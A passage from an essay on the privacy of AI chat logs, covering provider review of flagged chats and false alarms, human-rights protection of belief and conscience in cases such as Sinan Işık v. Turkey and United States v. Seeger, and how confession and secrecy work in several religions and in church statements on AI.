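A provider could let software read every chat without ever showing one to a person. The chatbot could still refuse to help or suggest where to find support. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes interventions of this kind, which interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help. This approach would suit the theft and most of the thousand false alarms, but it would not have helped the woman in Florida. Software that sent its flags straight to the police would be far worse than no monitoring, since more than 99% of its reports would be wrong.

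Narrow triggers are a better limit if they restrict the subject of a flag, which is safer than requiring more evidence of planning. Before Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI's threshold depended on how much evidence of planning a user had given, but someone with a real plan may not describe it. Reviewers could instead look only for intended violence and ongoing abuse, and ignore past crimes, drug use, sexual guilt and doubts about God. A classifier would still confuse some past harms with present ones, so reviewers should be free to dismiss a chat without recording what the user confessed.

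A second reviewer would add little work, since only 28 chats in the example above would need a second reading. If that reviewer were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, the police would receive about seven correct reports and, on average, fewer than one false one. Real reviewers who read the same words in the same office would share some mistakes, so the second reviewer should know the user's language and religious tradition and should judge the chat before seeing the first reviewer's conclusion. If both reviewers had to agree, about one in ten of the real threats the first reviewer caught would go unreported, so a disagreement should lead to a quick third opinion.

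Telling users that someone has read their chat is harder. Immediate notice could alert a man who is about to kill somebody or lead an abuser to punish his child. Providers could delay notice in those cases and give it promptly in the rest. OpenAI tells people it bans that they have broken its rules, but its published rules contain no promise to tell the far larger number whose chats a reviewer opened and dismissed. Some of them would be distressed to find out, but they would know who had heard their confession, as a penitent always does.

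OpenAI also lets people appeal against its enforcement decisions. An appeal may restore an account, but it can't recall a report from the police, and it would have done little for the Brazilian farmer while he was in custody. If a provider decides on appeal that a report was mistaken, it should have to send the police a correction, along with any chatbot replies it had left out.

Providers may keep flagged chats much longer than ordinary ones, so without a further rule, a false alarm could leave a harmless confession available to engineers for years. A ban on using these chats to train chatbots would have very little effect on the chatbots, because a thousand conversations are a tiny part of their training data. Extending the ban to classifiers would be harder, because prayers mistaken for threats are the examples that would teach a classifier to stop flagging them. Without such examples,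 it could keep making these errors against Muslims. The provider could ask for permission when it tells a user about the mistake, or use messages from paid donors.

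## Should faith and conscience get more protection than other secrets?

A state may read someone's medical records or bank statements if it has a good enough reason, but under the main human rights treaties it may never force a person to reveal what they believe. If that rule applied to chat logs, it would protect the convert more strongly than any privilege or data protection law, and it would protect the soldier too. So far, courts have applied it mostly to oaths and official forms.

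### The forum internum

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. People may manifest their beliefs, for example by worshipping or teaching, and states may limit this to protect public safety, order, health, morals or other people's rights. States may not interfere at all, even in an emergency, with the inner sphere of thought and belief, which lawyers call the forum internum. *General comment No. 22*, a 1993 interpretation of the treaty by the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors it, adds that no one may compel a person to reveal their thoughts or religion.

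In its *General comment No. 34* (2011), the Committee gives the same absolute protection to opinions, including political, scientific, historic and moral ones as well as religious ones.

In *Freedom of thought*, Ahmed Shaheed (2021), then the UN's independent expert on freedom of religion or belief, tried to define the right more precisely. He proposed that people should not have to reveal their thoughts, be punished for them or have them improperly altered, and that states should create conditions in which people can think freely. He admitted that the right was underdeveloped. The Human Rights Committee and the European Court of Human Rights had usually decided such cases on other grounds, so a lawyer for the convert would find few precedents.

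Shaheed also reported an argument that diaries, search histories and the contents of phones can be part of a person's thinking. A chat log fits that description at least as well, because the soldier is working out what he thinks as he types. But if chat logs counted as thought, no judge could ever order the disclosure of his log, or that of the man who writes that he will kill someone on Friday. Shaheed recognised this difficulty and noted that the right to privacy already protects diaries, with exceptions. Courts are unlikely to put whole chat logs beyond the reach of any warrant. The German rule, which protects intimate matters absolutely but not statements about specific crimes, is a more plausible model.

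### An oath and an identity card

Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which is separate from Article 9 of the GDPR, protects thought, conscience and religion. In *Alexandridis v. Greece* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights considered the oath that Greek lawyers took before they could practise. The procedure presumed that a new lawyer was an Orthodox Christian. Alexandridis could make a solemn declaration instead only by revealing that he was not Orthodox, and the Court found that this violated the Convention.

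Two years later, the Court decided *Sinan Işık v. Turkey* (2010). Işık was an Alevi. Some Alevi scholars regard their faith as a form of Islam, and others regard it as a separate religion. His identity card listed his religion as Islam, and he asked a Turkish court to change the entry to Alevi or, failing that, to remove it. That court consulted the state's Directorate of Religious Affairs, which advised that the Alevi faith was an interpretation of Islam. The court then rejected his request.

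The European Court ruled for Işık by six votes to one. It held that the right not to disclose one's religion belongs to the forum internum, and that Turkey had breached its duty of neutrality by deciding for itself what his religion was. Turkey had since allowed people to leave the religion box blank, but the Court thought a blank box would also make its holder stand out. Judge Cabral Barreto dissented because a person can ask for a blank box without saying what they believe. He has a point, since an atheist and a Christian could both make that request, but the majority was right about the practical effect. A police officer who sees one blank card among a hundred may single out its holder in either case.

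### Is an inference a compelled disclosure?

The European Court of Human Rights has treated clues to a person's beliefs as disclosures when the state created them. The Court's *Guide on Article 9 of the Convention* (2026) describes a Polish pupil whose school offered no ethics class as an alternative to religion, so his reports had a dash in place of a mark. In a Greek case, an official had written "choice of name" on a birth certificate, which implied that the child had not been christened. The Court ruled against the state in both cases. It also ruled for Greek parents in *Papageorgiou and Others v. Greece*, because the procedure for exempting their children from religious lessons forced them to act in a way that might reveal their beliefs.

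The convert chose to write about fasting, and OpenAI is not a state, so a model that guesses her religion from what she wrote has not compelled her to disclose anything in the sense of these rulings. The answer might change if a public university or benefits office required her to use a chatbot, since she would then have less choice about what she revealed.

Governments face a stricter rule. In *Işık* the Court said that state authorities may not "seek to discover" a person's religious beliefs, wording that applies even if they don't make the person do anything. A European government that ran a language model over chat logs to find out who fasts would be doing this. It could reply that the Court has tolerated some official records of religion. The Court accepted a German tax card on which two dashes showed that the holder paid no church tax, because only employers and tax officials would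 see the card. Few people would see a secret list of believers either, but its purpose would be much harder to defend.

Shaheed offers a better way to deal with inference than stretching the idea of compulsion. He argues that punishing people for their thoughts violates the right even when the punisher is wrong about what they think. The Human Rights Committee also forbids states to restrict anyone's rights because of their "actual, perceived or supposed opinions". This would protect a Hindu whom a model had mislabelled as a Muslim, which a rule about disclosure would not, since the Hindu has disclosed nothing.

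These treaties bind states and affect companies only indirectly, through a state's duty to protect people from others. Shaheed recommended that technology companies assess how their products might violate freedom of thought, including when third parties use them, and adopt methods such as differential privacy. Humanists International (2021), which represents non-religious groups, welcomed his report.

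### Is religion special?

Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher at the University of Chicago, argues in *Why Tolerate Religion?* (2013) that nothing about religion justifies protecting it more than other matters of conscience. In his view, religious belief is distinctive because it makes demands that believers treat as overriding, is partly insulated from evidence, and consoles people about suffering and death. He finds no good argument for toleration that depends on these features.

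One argument for protection is that people who did not know which convictions they would hold would choose rules protecting all of them. Another is that people live better when they can decide for themselves what to believe. Both apply equally to a soldier who also feels bound by an overriding demand. Religion is more insulated from evidence than secular morality is, but Leiter thinks this is hardly a reason for extra protection.

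Leiter was writing about exemptions from general laws, such as permission for a Sikh pupil to carry a ceremonial dagger at school, but his reasoning extends easily to privacy. Exposing a person's HIV status, sexuality or membership of a banned party can harm them as much as exposing their religion.

Andrew Koppelman, a law professor at Northwestern University, replied to an early version of the argument in *How Shall I Praise Thee?* (2010) and developed his own view in *Defending American Religious Neutrality* (2013). He agrees that no single feature makes religion special. People find many goods in it, including meaning, consolation, moral guidance and a sense of the sacred. Legislators can't measure how much each matters to each person, so they need a rough category that captures much of what people care about most. "Religion" does this reasonably well.

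Koppelman also objects that "conscience" would leave out much of religious life, because people do many religious things without feeling obliged to. The convert may feel bound to fast, but her wish to eat with Daniel in the evenings is not a duty. A rule that covered only what people consider morally binding would protect her first question but not her second.

His argument for a rough category is strongest when protection is scarce. A government at war can't excuse everyone from fighting, so it has to choose. But a provider that keeps the convert's question about fasting out of its training data could do the same for someone else's question about HIV, with little burden on anyone. Protection is scarce again in court, because every privileged conversation may deprive somebody of evidence. Making the log of the theft privileged would harm the colleague who lost the job. Leiter opposes exemptions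 that shift burdens onto other people, whether the claim is religious or not.

### The soldier

The Supreme Court considered secular conscience in *United States v. Seeger* (1965). Congress had exempted people from combat if their "religious training and belief" made them oppose all war, and it defined such belief by reference to a Supreme Being. Daniel Seeger would not say whether he believed in one and described his position as faith in "a purely ethical creed". The Court unanimously ruled for him, holding that a sincere belief qualifies if its place in a person's life is parallel to God's place in the life of an orthodox believer. In *Welsh v. United States* (1970), it accepted the claim of a man who had crossed out the word "religious" on his form.

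The European Court also accepts objectors without a religion. It ruled for a Greek man, Papavasilakis, because most of the board that interviewed him were servicemen after two university professors failed to attend. *General Comment 22 on Article 18 of the ICCPR*, a summary for conscientious objectors, explains that the UN committee bases a right to object on the conflict between conscience and a duty to use lethal force. The European Court also applies Article 9 outside the army. Its *Article 9* (2026) case list includes a July judgment about two people, one in pre-trial detention and one in a psychiatric hospital, who had asked Swiss authorities for a vegan diet on ethical grounds.

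The soldier would still not qualify as a conscientious objector, because he objects to only one order. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to exempt people who opposed only the Vietnam War, including a Catholic who believed his faith forbade him to fight in an unjust war. The European Court also requires a firm and permanent objection to any involvement in war.

But the soldier wants to think through an order without his commanders reading his thoughts, and he should not have to qualify as an objector to do that. The *Seeger* test would work against him, because somebody would have to read his messages to decide how central his convictions were. An objector accepts such questions in return for an exemption, but the soldier has not asked for one. Greek reasoning on identity cards, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, makes the same distinction, treating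 a voluntary disclosure to claim a right as "another matter".

A rule that protected faith but not secular conscience would protect a soldier who asked whether God would forgive him for refusing, but not one who asked whether he was a coward, even though both face the same danger.

### Confession is a Christian model

Clergy privilege grew out of Catholic confession. Many Protestants confess directly to God instead, and other religions handle guilt differently.

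Islamic teaching discourages confessing sins to other people, which is the act that the privilege protects. In a well-known saying collected by Bukhari and Muslim, the Prophet Muhammad criticises a man who sins at night and tells people about it in the morning, although God had concealed it. Muslims repent directly to God by stopping the sin, regretting it and resolving not to repeat it, and they must also make amends to anyone they harmed. However, scholars commonly allow a person to describe a sin to a teacher who can advise them. Muslims should also conceal other people's faults, and the Quran forbids them to spy on one another.

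A Muslim who had stolen from a shop might confess to a chatbot because he thought of it as telling nobody, but a reviewer who opened the chat would learn of the theft. Islam is the most common subject of religious requests to ChatGPT, so a rule built around confession to clergy probably fits many ChatGPT users badly.

In Judaism, people confess to God, and on Yom Kippur, the Day of Atonement, they often do so together, saying "we". According to the Mishnah, an early code of Jewish law, the day does not atone for a wrong against another person until the wrongdoer has appeased them. Rabbis have no equivalent of the seal of confession. Their duty to keep secrets comes from rules against talebearing that bind every Jew, and the Talmud teaches that a listener needs the speaker's permission to repeat even an ordinary conversation.

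The duty has limits, because the biblical verse that forbids talebearing also forbids standing by while a neighbour's life is in danger. A rabbi who learned of a plan to kill would generally have to warn the intended victim, whereas a priest who heard it in confession would have to stay silent. In *Lightman v. Flaum*, which New York's highest court declined to decide on religious grounds, the rabbis said that Jewish law had obliged them to speak.

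Other communities have no clergy. Many Quaker meetings appoint no minister, and a member facing a difficult decision can ask a few others to form a "clearness committee", which listens, asks questions and keeps the matter private. Sikhism has no ordained priesthood. The Bahá'í scriptures forbid people to seek absolution from one another. A privilege that depends on clergy either excludes these communities or forces a judge to pick a member as a substitute.

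It also excludes people whose faith has clergy but who cannot turn to them. A new convert may not know anyone in her new faith, and someone who was abused by a priest may never want to speak to one again. Both have good reasons to turn to an AI system instead.

The Jewish and Islamic rules are more useful precedents for a provider than the seal of confession. The seal binds priests because of their office, while the duties not to spread gossip or expose faults apply to anyone who learns a secret. These duties also leave more room for a warning when someone's life is at risk.

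### What religious bodies say about AI and secrecy

The Catholic Church holds that the seal of confession allows no exceptions, whatever civil law requires. The Apostolic Penitentiary, the Vatican tribunal that deals with matters of conscience, affirmed this in a 2019 note. Several governments and inquiries had been pressing for priests to report child abuse, and critics accused the Vatican of putting secrecy ahead of children.

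When Pope Francis discussed the note, he complained that some Church superiors were using people's confidences to decide how to run their groups, a problem closer to that of chat logs. Canon law, the Church's legal code, already forbids this. A confessor may not use what he learns in confession to the penitent's detriment, even if there is no risk of revealing it, and a person in authority may not use it in governing at all. Unlike the legal privilege, these rules restrict reuse as well as disclosure. By analogy, a provider could not justify every use of a confession by removing the name.

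Canon law also punishes anyone who uses a device to record a sacramental confession, real or simulated. Its drafters were presumably thinking of hidden microphones, and the rule probably doesn't apply to Father Justin, since no priest was speaking. But it shows that the Church regards a recording as harmful in itself.

The Vatican's statements on AI are more general. *Antiqua et Nova*, which two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, warns that personal data can touch on a person's inner life and perhaps their conscience, and that AI can now extract patterns of thinking from very little information. *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* says the Pope's 2026 encyclical, a letter on Church teaching, carries more authority than *Antiqua et Nova*.

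In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) argues that AI systems have no moral conscience and that, although they may "simulate empathy and understanding", they do not understand what they produce. Christian Today's *Pope warns of digital neocolonialism* reports his concern about the extraction and exploitation of personal data. *From Dignitatis Humanae to Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), published by ICLRS, a law and religion centre at Brigham Young University, finds a shift in the encyclical from protecting conscience by law to protecting the conditions in which people form it, including transparency and data protection. This would support limits on what providers do with the soldier's message, though it is far from a specific rule.

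Protestant and Latter-day Saint bodies have reached similar conclusions through different reasoning. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. It describes privacy as a right that neither governments nor companies should violate, even for the common good. It also says that informed consent alone does not justify collecting or exploiting personal data. That is stricter than European law, which would let a provider train on the convert's chats if she explicitly agreed.

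In 2024, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints published principles for its own use of AI, in which it promised to safeguard sacred and personal information. This promise is narrower, but it binds the church that made it. Churches that defend the secrecy of confession might be expected to hold their own chatbots to the same standard. A church that gives its members a custom GPT under OpenAI's ordinary terms does not do this.

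### A rule for religion or for every intimate secret

The man's message shows the weakness of a rule that protects only religious disclosures. If he left out his question about God's forgiveness, his admission would lose its protection. People would soon learn to mention God, much as Robbins expected them to misuse a "therapy mode". Someone would also have to sort religious chats from the rest, which creates labels that can expose believers. They might even have to decide, as the Turkish court did, whether a person's faith counts as a separate religion.

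The lists of believers in the Netherlands and Xinjiang show how dangerous religious data can be, but persecutors have used other personal data too. German police kept lists of homosexual men, which the Nazis later used to find and arrest them. The EU's list of protected data puts belief alongside health, sex life and politics, and this seems the better starting point for limits on how providers reuse chats. To protect the man and the soldier fully, the list would also have to include guilt and secular conscience, which don't fit well into its existing categories.

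The main argument for a narrow rule is that it can be stronger. A rule covering every intimate secret would need many exceptions, because people who sue over an injury have to reveal medical facts, and parents in a custody dispute may have to reveal much more. Legislators who wanted an absolute rule would have to limit it to information that courts and governments can nearly always do without.

Governments rarely need to know what people believe, so an absolute rule could forbid them from searching chats for beliefs and from punishing anyone for a belief, real or inferred. The rule should cover secular convictions as well as religious ones. Police could still search a log for evidence of a fire or a killing, even though they might come across a belief while doing so.

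Such a rule is hardest to defend when a government wants the information for a good reason, as the EEOC did when it looked for Jewish employees who might have been harassed. Under this rule, the EEOC could not have demanded the list and would have had to rely on employees who chose to come forward.
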